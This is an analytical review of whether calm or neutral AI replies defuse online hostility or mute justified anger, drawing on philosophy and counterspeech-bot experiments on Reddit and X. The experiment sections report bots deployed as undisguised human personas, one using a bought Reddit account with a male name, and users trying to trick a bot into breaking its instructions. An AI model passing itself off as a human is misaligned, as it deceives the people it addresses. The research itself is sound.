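This explanation is plausible but largely untested for neutral replies. Johnson and Connelly's experiment concerned displays of anger and disappointment, and evidence that anger conveys information doesn't establish what a lack of anger conveys. Calm can also reassure. Passengers in bad turbulence generally want the pilot to sound calm, because the pilot knows the danger and can do something about it. A bot can't repair a wall, so its calm is less comforting. People might respond better to the same words from the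 engineer in charge.

### Do people want impartiality from a machine?

Defenders of neutral replies can answer that people expect some roles to be impartial. A judge, mediator or forum moderator who favored one side would lose the other's trust. Silver and Shaw suspected that judges, senior officials and journalists might suffer less for declining to take a side, since observers could attribute it to the rules of the job. Readers who see an AI system as a kind of referee may excuse its neutrality in the same way. *The preference for attitude neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) also presents evidence that some people prefer neutral attitudes to strong ones.

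Silver and Shaw's experiments give this defence only limited support. Participants guessed that the judge who wouldn't discuss abortion was hiding a view, and the audience affected their guesses even more for him than for the businessman or the representative. In a later experiment, a county judge told an interviewer that he was neutral on gun control. His trust score was 3.86 if he was about to retire and 3.19 if he was about to seek re-election. Being a judge didn't protect either man from suspicion, although both were speaking in public, and the norm of impartiality is presumably stronger when a judge is hearing a case.

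A language model has no election to win, and many readers may assume that it has no private opinion to hide. It would then be like the retiring judge, or the businesswoman who really was neutral. But the company behind the model has customers on both sides of most arguments and an obvious interest in offending neither side. Readers who think of the company could find the model's reply as strategic as a politician's.

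The comparison with judges and mediators is also a weaker defense of neutral AI replies than it first appears. Judges stay impartial during a case and then decide it. An X user who asks Grok to settle a point wants a ruling, and "many perspectives" doesn't provide one. Mediators don't have to rule, but they are supposed to listen, ask questions and show each side that they have understood. Their role allows them to take no position, but it doesn't require a flat tone or excuse ignoring what someone has said.

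### Where the two views make different predictions

On both views, a flat reply will usually do less harm than an insult. An experimenter would therefore have to compare several calm replies with each other, and with no reply, to tell the two views apart.

If low emotion steadies a thread, flat and acknowledging replies should work about equally well, but if unresponsiveness is the problem, acknowledging replies should do better. Silver and Shaw's results also suggest that, on a moral question, readers will trust a calm reply more if it disagrees with them than if it declines to take a side. However, trust and hostility are different outcomes, since people can distrust a bot without insulting anyone.

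The person with the grievance should also react worse than the onlookers, because only she can feel brushed off by the reply. The calming view is mostly about onlookers, so both views could be right about the same thread. For example, the neighbours might write milder comments while the flood victim gets angrier. A study that averaged everyone's comments might miss both effects because they could cancel out.

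The two views disagree most clearly about whether a flat reply is better than silence. It should be if neutrality calms people, but it could be worse if neutrality seems detached or insincere, since a flood victim may be hurt less by strangers ignoring her than by a reply that ignores her flooded kitchen. The experimenter would also need to check whom she attacks next. If she swears at the bot and leaves her neighbours alone, the thread's toxicity score will rise, but the neighbours may consider it an improvement.

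## The view that constant neutrality would mute concern and moral stance

The two views so far concern whether a calm reply settles the people in a thread or makes them feel dismissed. Fan and Xu also worried that constant neutrality could suppress moral stance. That would harm public debate even if neutral replies calmed everyone, because some people may have been right to be angry, and others may have needed to hear that anger.

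In a hypothetical town, the tap water has smelled of solvent since spring. On a local online page, residents accuse a nearby chemical company of poisoning them. "They knew about that leak for two years and let my kids bathe in it," one mother writes. Someone calls the plant's manager a liar, and a man adds, "I hope his kids get sick too." Several neighbours who work at the plant tell everyone to wait for the test results. An AI assistant answers each comment in the same even tone, giving the date the results are due and a phone number.

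Critics would say the assistant treats the mother as though she were part of the same problem as the man, while its defenders would say comments like his are why the thread needs the assistant.

### Anger that fits the facts

The philosophical case for the mother's anger draws on *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018), which begins with a 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what slavery and segregation had done to Black Americans. Buckley didn't dispute the history but asked what they proposed to do now and warned that confrontation would end in violence.

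Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse for the angry person, but replies that this doesn't settle whether the anger is fitting. If an unfaithful lover warns that getting angry will only lead to more cheating, the warning may be accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint and gives the betrayed partner a second reason to be angry.

On Srinivasan's account, anger is apt only if someone has done wrong, not merely disappointed the angry person. The angry person must also know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Srinivasan doesn't offer this as a complete definition. The mother's anger is apt if the company knew about the leak and did nothing, and she knows that. If she had good reason to believe it but the company turns out to be innocent, Srinivasan would call her anger excusable but not apt.

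Srinivasan explains why apt anger matters even if it achieves nothing by comparing it to appreciating beauty. Someone who knows about an injustice and acts correctly but feels nothing seems to be missing something, much like a person who knows that a painting is beautiful but is unmoved by it. People also use anger to tell others that something is wrong and to ask them to share that judgment. The mother is doing this as well as requesting a test date, so the assistant's reply leaves part of her comment unanswered.

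None of this requires the assistant to act furious, which could easily seem insincere. The value Srinivasan describes lies in the mother's anger, and a calm reply doesn't automatically remove that value. Her argument counts against neutral replies only if they discourage people from feeling or expressing apt anger, or lead onlookers to see it as a malfunction. Whether AI text changes what people write is a separate, empirical question.

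One response is that the mother can feel as angry as she likes if she writes calmly, but Srinivasan doubts that most people can separate feeling anger from expressing it so neatly, since raising one's voice is often part of being angry. Training can change how people express anger, but it takes effort. A chatbot seems to offer a shortcut because it can remove the anger from a draft in seconds without changing how the writer feels. But neighbours who read the measured comment might not realize how serious the mother thinks the problem is.

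Srinivasan also describes what she calls affective injustice. If officials ignore residents who sound angry, the mother must choose between expressing anger that fits what happened and getting her water fixed. The choice is hardest for people already stereotyped as shrill or violent. An official who takes only calm comments seriously may therefore burden some people much more than others, even if the same rule applies to everyone.

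Not all philosophers accept the idea of apt anger. *Reframing Affective Injustice* argues that anger can be permissible and even useful, but that calling it apt is harder to justify because anger so easily misleads people. On this view, the mother would still have a right to her anger, and the neighbours would have a reason to check whether it is misleading her.

### Who has to calm down?

In 1963, eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, published a statement about civil rights demonstrations in the city. According to the text reprinted with *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, they appealed to both Black and white residents to observe law and order, but also asked Black residents to withdraw their support from the demonstrations and pursue their case through the courts and negotiation. The appeal sounded even-handed, but Black residents would have given up their main source of pressure while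 segregation remained in place.

In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963), Martin Luther King Jr. complained that his critics deplored the demonstrations without showing similar concern about the conditions behind them. He contrasted a "negative peace", the absence of tension, with a "positive peace", the presence of justice. In his view, the protesters were exposing existing tension rather than creating it.

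King also had reasons not to wait. Local merchants had promised to take down humiliating racial signs, and the movement had agreed to stop demonstrating. A few signs came down briefly, and the rest stayed up. The movement later postponed its campaign twice because of a mayoral election. By the same reasoning, telling the residents in the water thread to "wait for the results" is fair the first time, but less fair if the company has already missed three deadlines.

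The letter offers weaker support for furious posting, however. King wanted nonviolent pressure that would force the city to negotiate, and volunteers attended workshops where they asked themselves, "Are you able to accept blows without retaliating?" He addressed his critics courteously and credited them with good will, but made clear which side he was on. The letter is therefore a strong argument against telling people to wait or pretending both sides have equal complaints, but a much weaker one against merely staying calm in a reply.

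Myisha Cherry's *The Case for Rage* (2021) defends anger more directly. She argues for "Lordean rage", named after the poet Audre Lorde, which is anger at racism that aims to change things. She distinguishes it from rage that aims to destroy people or blames the wrong ones. On this view, telling people who feel Lordean rage to calm down burdens those who already have a grievance while requiring little of those who caused it. Cherry's distinctions also mean that someone can defend rage without defending every angry comment.

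Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. They argue that polarization, the distance between political groups, often grows because an excluded group demands equal standing and a dominant group resists, though researchers often treat it as a danger to democracy. Black Lives Matter, for instance, advanced police reform and provoked an intense backlash. A platform that measured success by how warmly groups felt about each other might have preferred the movement to stay quiet.

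They acknowledge that polarization becomes a problem when groups stop tolerating each other or no longer trust the other side to hold fair elections. Their evidence comes mainly from racial politics in the United States, and it concerns movements rather than comment threads. It shows that rising conflict can accompany progress, but not that any particular quarrel is productive. The residents and the plant workers may come to hate each other without getting the leaking pipe fixed.

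### Does anger get people to act?

Some of the evidence that anger is useful comes from surveys about climate change. In *From anger to action*, Stanley, Hogg and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 5,000 Australians and found that people who were angrier about climate change reported more activism and more efforts to reduce their own impact. Gregersen, Andersen and Tvinnereim (2023) surveyed about 2,000 Norwegians for *The strength and content of climate anger* and also asked what made them angry. Of the emotions they measured, anger had the strongest link with activism.

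These are correlations from surveys, so they can't show that anger caused the activism. People who join a campaign may become angrier as they learn more, or a strong concern about the climate may lead to both. People also reported their own behaviour, and their reports may have been inaccurate. A better test would change how angry people were and then count how many attended a meeting or signed a petition. Even that wouldn't show whether insulting strangers online helps a cause.

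Xu and colleagues, who cite both studies, suggest that neutral AI text could defuse heated arguments about the climate, but also that more fear and anger in AI text could raise awareness and encourage action. They then call managing public emotions "crucial for governance of public opinion". That phrase would alarm critics of neutral replies, since the public is often angry with the people who govern.

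In a recent interview, also titled *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), Srinivasan emphasizes organization more than she did in the original paper. She says apt anger is most often counterproductive when no movement directs it, and that movements teach people to avoid provocation and identify who is really responsible. The residents might therefore benefit more from a calm reply explaining how to request the company's inspection records than from another furious comment or a reply that gave only the test date.

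### The case for some cooling

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees that people should protest against serious wrongs, but she wants them to give up the part of anger that seeks payback. In a speech published in *A Philosophical Approach to Anger and Fear* (Nussbaum and Guyer, 2018), she starts from Aristotle's definition of anger as a painful response to serious damage that someone has wrongfully done to a person or thing we care about, combined with a wish for payback. She calls recognizing the wrong productive when the facts are right, but argues that payback is empty because hurting the wrongdoer can't undo the damage.

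Nussbaum thinks people want payback partly because they feel powerless. That seems plausible in the water thread. Nobody there can repair the pipe tonight, but anyone can frighten the manager's family, and doing so might feel like taking control. Her model is King, who accepted that anger brought people into his movement and said the movement had to "channelize" it. For Nussbaum, that meant losing the desire for revenge while continuing to protest.

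Srinivasan disputes the definition. She says that when a friend betrays us, we may want the friend to recognize and share our pain without wanting them to break a leg. Suppose another resident writes that the manager "should have to drink a glass of it". Nussbaum could read this as a wish for payback, whereas Srinivasan could read it as a demand that he understand what he has done. A moderator who deleted the comment might be removing either a threat or a vivid complaint.

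The political theorist Teresa Bejan defends a more permissive kind of restraint in her talk *Is civility a sham?* (Bejan, 2018). She recommends "mere civility", the ability to disagree fundamentally without making it impossible to live together tomorrow. The idea comes from Roger Williams, a 17th-century defender of religious toleration. According to the Jack Miller Center's *How to Be Civil When We Vehemently Disagree*, his version was minimal and sometimes openly contemptuous. Mere civility is therefore much less demanding than politeness and doesn't require a flat tone.

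Bejan is also wary of people who demand civility. AllSides' *Is Civility a Bogus Concept After All?* quotes her saying that some use the word to dismiss opponents as unacceptable while avoiding "the trouble of actually making an argument". She would presumably object to an assistant that answered the mother's accusation by criticizing its tone.

Messina (2022), in *Ethics in Conversation*, thinks Bejan asks too little. He argues that people discussing public matters have good, though not absolute, reasons to engage rationally with what others have said, and that doing so also helps keep the discussion calm. In the water thread, this would favour asking when the company learned of the leak over calling the manager a liar. But the manager may already know the answer, while the residents have to find it. A critic of Bejan in The Immanent Frame similarly asks whether people who criticise injustice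 should have to keep a conversation going.

The best empirical case for cooling discussions down is that social media may exaggerate anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and found that people whose outraged tweets earned more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. They found the same effect in two experiments with 240 people on a simulated network. Users also adapted to the norms of their networks, and likes and shares made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

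Readers tend to overestimate the anger behind the posts they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they posted and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the tweets overestimated that outrage on average, especially if they spent more time learning about politics on social media. In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to think that whole groups were angrier, more extreme and more hostile to the other side.

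If this happens in the water thread, the plant workers may think their neighbours hate them more than they do, and answer accordingly. Calming the thread somewhat would then make it reflect the town's feelings more accurately. However, neither study shows that people were angrier than the facts warranted. Likes can reward exaggeration, but they can also encourage a cautious person to voice a justified complaint. Both studies are also about the outrage people express or perceive, and reducing that is different from reducing the outrage they feel.

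The assistant may also be able to correct the misperception without asking anyone to calm down. It could report that 40 comments ask for the inspection records and two threaten the manager. The workers would then learn that most of their neighbours want answers, and the mother's accusation would remain as forceful as before.

### Can a reply reduce hostility but leave the anger?

Nussbaum and Srinivasan disagree about what anger is, but they would probably agree about most of the comments in the water thread. Bejan's standard would also allow most of them (see the likely verdicts below).

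| Comment | Srinivasan | Nussbaum | Bejan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They knew about that leak for two years and let my kids bathe in it." | Apt, if it's true and she knows it | Legitimate protest, if true | Allowed |
| "The manager is a liar." | Apt, if he lied | Legitimate protest, if he lied | Allowed, even with contempt |
| "He should have to drink a glass of it." | Perhaps a demand for recognition | Probably payback | Probably allowed |
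| "I hope his kids get sick too." | Hard to defend, since his children did nothing | Payback | Doubtful, since it makes living together harder |

If a reply could discourage the last comment without discouraging the first, much of the dispute about calming people would be resolved. King's movement shows that people can stay angry without attacking anyone, but its members prepared together for weeks and supported each other. A single reply from a stranger's software is a much weaker intervention. It might still persuade the man to delete his comment, particularly if it acknowledged his fear about the water before objecting to the threat.

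A developer can also easily build an assistant that reduces the wrong thing. If the developer trains it to lower the average anger score in each thread, it could do so by discouraging the mother as well as the man, and it might have more success with the mother because she is more reasonable. The score would fall even if every threat remained. A fairer test would count threats and insults separately from accusations, requests for evidence and offers to organize.

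The computer scientist Jonathan Stray has proposed a more suitable goal for platforms, "conflict transformation", which tries to make conflict more constructive without suppressing it (Hendrix, 2021, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*). In the water thread, success might mean that the residents and workers jointly demand the records, even if they still blame each other.

### Who decides which anger is excessive?

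Judging whether anger is apt requires knowing what happened and whether it was wrong. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out that deciding whether it was wrong requires a theory of morality that doesn't depend on the anger itself. For example, residents might think it unforgivable that a company hid a leak for two years, while the company thinks it was following the rules. An assistant that calls either of them excessive has taken a side, even if it does so gently.

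Scoring toxicity doesn't avoid the problem. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) quotes a critic who says that "toxicity" has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use the word to avoid hard debates about democratic governance. A moderator in another country could read "They're poisoning us" as an inflammatory attack, when the residents mean it as a factual claim that can be tested.

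In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel say that reducing polarization isn't a reasonable goal when one side's views are racist, sexist or otherwise contrary to a democratic constitution. They therefore limited their chatbot experiments to positions they considered suitable for democratic debate. That is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but on a platform, whoever decides which positions are suitable has considerable power over which grievances a bot tries to soften.

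If the company in the water thread did poison the water, an assistant that keeps telling people to wait may delay a warning while children continue to drink it. If the company is innocent, an assistant that endorses the residents' anger may help turn a town against it. The assistant can't know which is true before the results arrive, but the company may already know, so a rule against accusations without proof would favour the side that holds the records.

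Some useful replies don't depend on the answer. The assistant could explain how to get bottled water, say that the company should release its inspection records, and tell the man to leave the manager's children out of it. These replies take a firm position on safety, openness and threats without deciding who is guilty, and they can do so calmly. A defender of apt anger could accept them all, as long as the residents' accusation stays visible.

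Such a reply can't provide another resident's indignation. The mother is partly asking whether her neighbours think she is right, and a machine can't answer for them. One calm reply among 40 comments from neighbours would hardly matter, but if assistants wrote most of the replies, she could learn everything known about the leak without finding out whether anyone else in town was angry about it.

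## Whether calm AI replies change how hostile people behave

To test whether replies can make hostile people more civil, researchers have sent AI or scripted replies to users who had just attacked someone online, and have asked volunteers to argue with an opponent whose words came from a language model. The volunteers were more civil when the opponent was respectful, but researchers have found much less evidence of lasting change. In two experiments, researchers randomly chose which hostile users would get AI replies and then followed the users' behaviour for weeks. They did not find in either experiment that the replies reliably made people less hostile.

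### What people write straight back

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, separated the effect of an argument's tone from the effects of its content. In the summer of 2023, they asked roughly 3,300 people in the United States and Britain to imagine posting on social media about the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument to each post. Participants saw the counterargument as coming from another social media user and replied to it.

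The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument: whether it was respectful or disrespectful, whether it cited evidence or only expressed feelings such as anger and sadness, whether it was open to compromise, and whether its supposed author belonged to the participant's party or the opposing party, or named no party. The model wrote the sentences for each feature separately, so that asking for a rude tone couldn't also make the evidence worse. If a participant had written that the council should have fixed the flood wall years ago, a respectful counterargument might have started with "With respect, I disagree" and a disrespectful one with "Oh brilliant!", but both would then have cited the same repair costs.

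Three coders judged the participants' replies. They counted a reply as high-quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either gave a clear reason or showed a willingness to compromise.

| Change in the counterargument | Increase in high-quality replies |
|---|---|
| Respectful instead of disrespectful | 9 percentage points |
| Evidence instead of emotion | 6 points |
| Open to compromise instead of closed to it | 5 points |
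| No party named instead of either party | 4–5 points |

With all four changes together, the estimated share of high-quality replies rose from 24% to 47%. Only about 300 people saw the best or the worst combination, and among them the shares were 47% and 29% respectively. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025), a press summary of the study, says that respect and willingness to compromise can double the chance of a good reply. That overstates the effect of tone, because the doubling also required giving evidence and not mentioning a party.

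Part of the tone effect is mirroring. People who received a disrespectful argument were more likely to reply disrespectfully, and a disrespectful reply couldn't count as high-quality. Rudeness also made the supposed author seem less well informed, even though the researchers varied tone separately from evidence. Evidence and openness to compromise each reduced disrespectful replies too, and improved the quality of replies about as much when the counterargument was rude as when it was polite.

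*Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* reports similar matching outside a survey. Replies tended to appeal to facts when the politicians' tweets did, and to belief when the tweets did. This held even when the same two people talked on different occasions. People may therefore copy whether an opponent appeals to facts or belief, as well as the opponent's manners.

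No feature of the counterarguments changed how strongly participants held their opinions, and tone had no detectable effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other side. However, in *what drives polarization*, Wippell describes experiments by Velez and Liu as showing that tone and emotional content can drive polarization. Those experiments also used AI to write tailored counterarguments.

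The study by Heide-Jørgensen and his colleagues is limited as evidence that calm replies settle a thread, mainly because it compared respect with ridicule. The result is a good reason for a bot not to mock people, but it doesn't show whether a polite bot is better than no bot. The participants had also volunteered for a survey and knew that nobody would read their reply in a real argument. Someone who has just insulted a stranger may be harder to win over.

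### An early bot that posed as a person

The most encouraging result with actual offenders comes from a bot that didn't use a modern language model. In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) had software monitor two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months. When it detected a personal attack, the bot waited three to six minutes, then replied publicly with a message assembled from prewritten pieces.

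The researchers wanted the bot to pass for a man, so they bought a Reddit account with an existing history, gave it a male-sounding name, and had a team member use it to post ordinary comments on topics like jazz albums and octopus behavior.

The bot used three kinds of message. In the first, it acknowledged the attacker's feelings and then disapproved of the attack, for example by saying "i hear you, bro" and suggesting kinder words. In the second, it appealed to general values such as respect, and in the third, it asked the attacker to think about the other person's feelings. All three were chatty and friendly, sometimes with smiley faces, so they were calm but not emotionally neutral.

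For each user, the researchers compared personal attacks as a share of all comments in the 60 days before and after the bot's reply.

| Message | Users | Attacks per 100 comments before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| General values | 141 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Empathy for the target | 105 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| None (control group) | 437 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The fall in each group was significantly larger than the change in the control group, but the effects of the three messages didn't differ significantly.

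This is weaker evidence that friendly replies work than it first appears, because the control group differed from the people who received them. Its members came from other Reddit communities, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to a group at random. The bot also replied to people just after they had attacked someone, whereas the comparison date for each control user was random. People often behave better after their most hostile moments whatever anyone says to them, so some of the improvement could have happened without the bot.

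Bilewicz and colleagues also apparently kept only users who commented at least as often after the reply as before. If the bot annoyed some people into leaving or embarrassed others into posting less, the results wouldn't show it. They found support for their conclusion when they compared r/MensRights with similar communities, but they acknowledged the problem and called for a fully randomized experiment.

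### AI replies to hateful posts on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran such an experiment with a language model in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. In June and July 2024, they searched X for posts containing slurs and other terms associated with hate speech, checked the results by hand, and randomly assigned the people who had written the posts to five groups. One group got no reply. Each person in the other four got one public reply from an account that looked like an ordinary user's. The final analysis covered 2,664 people.

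Some replies appealed to empathy for the people under attack, and others warned that hateful posts could damage the poster's reputation, career or relationships. Within each approach, some people received one of five fixed messages and others received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to their post. The researchers thought that explaining why a particular post was offensive might work better than a stock message.

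The researchers recorded whether people deleted the original post, how many hateful posts they wrote in the next two weeks, and how much the average toxicity score of their posts changed. Software identified the hateful posts among up to 100 recent posts per person. In the table, "significant" means the group differed from the no-reply group by more than chance would easily explain, after the researchers adjusted for things like earlier hateful posts.

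| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI, empathy | 3.7% (significant) | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 (significant) | +1.9% |
| AI, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the fixed warnings produced a significant improvement, reducing later hateful posts by about one per person. The AI's empathetic replies made people less likely to delete their posts. The fixed empathetic messages had nearly the same effect, though it narrowly missed significance. Perhaps people who might have quietly deleted a post didn't want to seem to give in to a public rebuke.

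The 9.7% rise in toxicity after empathetic AI replies, the most worrying result in the table, was not significantly different from the 3.4% rise with no reply. Relative changes in toxicity can be very noisy, since a small absolute change is a large percentage for someone whose earlier posts were mild.

Bär and colleagues also compared the AI replies directly with the fixed ones. People who got an AI warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got a fixed warning. Toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after an AI appeal to empathy than after a fixed one. These two differences were significant, but those in the other four comparisons were not.

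These results are fragile. The main analysis included 18 comparisons, of which about one would appear significant by chance even if none of the replies had an effect. The p-values for the two direct comparisons were 0.032 and 0.048, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. When the researchers allowed the effects to differ for paying subscribers to X, the difference between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant. Subscribers responded worse than other users to the empathetic AI replies, writing more hateful posts and becoming more toxic.

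The data therefore support no conclusion much stronger than "may backfire." Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, summarize the experiment as showing that tailored replies could increase toxicity, but this is true only in comparison with the fixed empathetic messages, not with no reply. The experiment gives much stronger reason to doubt that the AI replies helped.

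The AI warnings are this research's closest example of an emotionally neutral AI reply, because Llama 3 was instructed to "maintain a neutral and factual tone". People who got them wrote almost exactly as many hateful posts as people who got no warning. The fixed warnings weren't especially emotional either, so it's hard to attribute the difference between the two kinds of warning to neutrality.

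A more likely explanation is that the messages differed in content. The fixed warnings were mostly about the poster's future, and one read "today's post could easily become tomorrow's regret". The AI warnings usually began with an explanation of what was wrong with the post. One user who had called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite was told first that such labels can perpetuate harmful stereotypes, and then about the risk to a person's reputation. Some people may have taken this as a lecture. Bär and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people recognized that AI had written the tailored warnings and felt deceived.

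Tailored replies can still look better to people who aren't the target. Cima and colleagues tried 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments, with different combinations of training data, earlier messages in the thread and the commenter's history. Some tailored replies seemed more persuasive to human judges than generic ones did, though several kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The people who wrote the toxic comments might have disagreed with these judgments.

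### Private conversations after a removed comment

When a hostile person gets a single public reply, they have little chance to explain themselves and an audience to perform for. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried private conversations instead, working with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. These ranged from r/aww, where 37 million members share cute pictures, to the much smaller r/unitedstatesofindia.

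The researchers looked for people whose comments had been both removed from one of these communities and given a high toxicity score by Perspective. They invited 7,393 of them to chat with a bot about their behaviour online, and 893 agreed. Some of the 893 were randomly assigned to a control group, which the bot did not message. The bot, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, sent the others a private message. The conversations could last for 50 messages, but the median was three from each side.

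In the first wave, from August to December 2023, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version then tried to explain why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third emphasized the community's rules and norms.

Every version had instructions to be "kind and empathetic", but many users found the bots condescending, especially when the bots told stories or cited norms. One user asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Another called a bot's long list of ways to be more civil "silly and unnecessary".

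The bot treated the comment as wrong from the start, and kind wording doesn't hide that judgment. Users also complained that the bot didn't know enough about what had provoked them. Someone who thinks they were defending themselves against a bully may not want a gentle explanation of why name-calling is unproductive.

Foote and colleagues redesigned the bot for a second wave, from December 2023 to April 2024. They changed several things at once:

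- The invitation asked people to talk about how they interacted on Reddit and no longer mentioned the removed comment.
- The bot's first question was either about what makes online conversations productive or about something the person wasn't proud of having done online.
- The prompt told the bot to be "really casual and friendly", to avoid judging people, and to encourage them to reflect on their behaviour in general.

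The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some users thanked the bot or asked for advice. One described feeling lonely and lashing out when strangers online rejected them.

Foote and colleagues report that the bots never responded with anger or frustration in either wave, even when users swore at them, insulted them or tried to trick them into breaking their instructions. Calmness alone therefore can't explain why the second wave went better. The new opening question and the less judgmental wording are more plausible explanations.

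Part of the improvement may also have come from a change in who took part. About 20% of the people invited in the first wave agreed to chat, compared with 9% in the second. The first invitation may have attracted people who were angry about losing a comment and wanted to argue about it. Because the researchers assigned people at random only within each wave, they can't separate the effect of the redesign from the effect of having different participants.

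One clear advantage of the bots' calm was that people who tried to provoke them often got bored and gave up. Someone who trolls to get a reaction will be disappointed by a bot that never reacts, but can easily find a more rewarding target elsewhere on Reddit.

Foote and colleagues compared people's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured average toxicity, the proportion of toxic comments, whether moderators removed another comment, and how much people posted. In the second wave, they also checked whether Reddit suspended the account. None of the bots significantly changed any of these outcomes compared with the control group.

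The researchers estimated that roughly 60–70% of the control group had another comment removed within the four weeks, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In the second wave, the estimated effect of talking to a bot on this figure was close to zero, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, particularly because the analysis counted everyone assigned to a bot, including people who never answered its first question.

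The gap between what people told the bot and what they did afterwards has several possible explanations. Some users may have expressed regret because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Others already knew their comments were toxic, so the conversation didn't tell them anything new. One said they enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard" without real consequences.

Foote and colleagues favour the explanation that the people who had good conversations already rarely posted toxic comments, so they had little to improve. Users with more toxic histories were more likely to have hostile conversations. (They report that a large increase in past toxicity raised the probability of hostility by 0.801, but this seems to be a misread coefficient. The appendix implies a rise of only about 0.32, even between the lowest and highest possible toxicity scores.) However, people who reflected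 on their behaviour didn't improve significantly more than people who didn't, so the experiment gives no sign that good conversations helped and bad ones offset the benefit.

### Fewer likes are not less hostility

An AI reply might not change the person who wrote a hateful post but still affect how others respond to it. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024) tested this on Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*. Over almost four weeks in August and September 2023, their bot posted 753 replies under such tweets, and they left another 729 tweets alone for comparison.

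GPT-4 wrote the replies using 23 articles the researchers had checked, on subjects such as how much tax Ukrainians pay in Poland. A person approved each reply before the bot posted it. The reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, mostly because the original tweet wasn't hateful.

The bot's profile advertised "neutral and empathetic discussions", but its prompt instructed GPT-4 to write casually, as a Polish person in their twenties who believed in helping others, and to fight hateful or false claims. The replies therefore took a clear side, usually by citing a fact and often by linking to an article.

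Podolak and colleagues reported that engagement, which they defined as the likes a tweet gained divided by the views it gained, fell by more than 20%. Tweets that started a discussion and gained at least ten views averaged about 35 likes per 1,000 views without a reply and 27 with one (0.0346 versus 0.0266), which is 23% lower.

This was the only significant result of four. Among tweets that started a discussion and gained at least 100 views, engagement was 8% lower with the bot's reply. Among hateful tweets that were themselves replies, it was 8% higher for those that gained at least ten views and 16% lower for those that gained at least 100. A significant drop in only one subset is some evidence that the replies discouraged likes, but it isn't very strong.

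Even a reliable drop wouldn't mean that anyone had become less hostile. A reader who scrolls past a hateful tweet without liking it may dislike refugees as much as before. The researchers also didn't measure what the tweet's author posted afterwards, so the result would be the same even if the author kept posting similar tweets.

The bot also seems to have started arguments. In the same group of tweets where likes per view fell by 23%, replies per view from other users rose by 158%. Among hateful tweets that were themselves replies and gained at least ten views, the rise was 387%. The researchers suggest that many of the extra replies may have come from the tweet's author or from people already following the discussion, but they didn't analyse the content, so some replies might have supported refugees and others might have insulted the bot. The engagement score would therefore record a success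 if a tweet got fewer likes, even if its author kept replying angrily to the bot.

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied onlookers more directly by recruiting people who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet in public discussions. Each participant read eight hateful posts with replies from a chatbot called Civilbot, rated the replies, and said how willing they would be to respond themselves and how confident they would feel doing so. The replies varied in whether they asked a question, whether their tone was positive or negative, and whether they appealed to reason or emotion.

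Replies that appealed to reason generally worked better than those that denounced the hateful person or expressed support for the target, especially when the tone was friendly. Some participants thought the bot helped calm people down. A good reply could encourage people to speak up, or make them feel that the bot had already done it for them. Bad replies discouraged some people from joining in but frustrated others enough that they wanted to. These reactions came from a study, so they don't show what the same people would do in a live thread.

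### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they asked different questions.

| Experiment | Who received the reply | Setting | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | Survey volunteers | One simulated exchange | Rude replies | More civil answers at once |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Reddit users who had attacked someone | Public replies | Users of other communities | Fewer attacks over 60 days |
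| Bär and colleagues | X users who had posted hate speech | One public reply | No reply | No reliable benefit from AI replies over two weeks |
| Foote and colleagues | Reddit users with a removed comment | Private conversation | No conversation | No significant change over four weeks |
| Podolak and colleagues | Authors of hateful tweets | One public reply | No reply | Fewer likes per view on some tweets |

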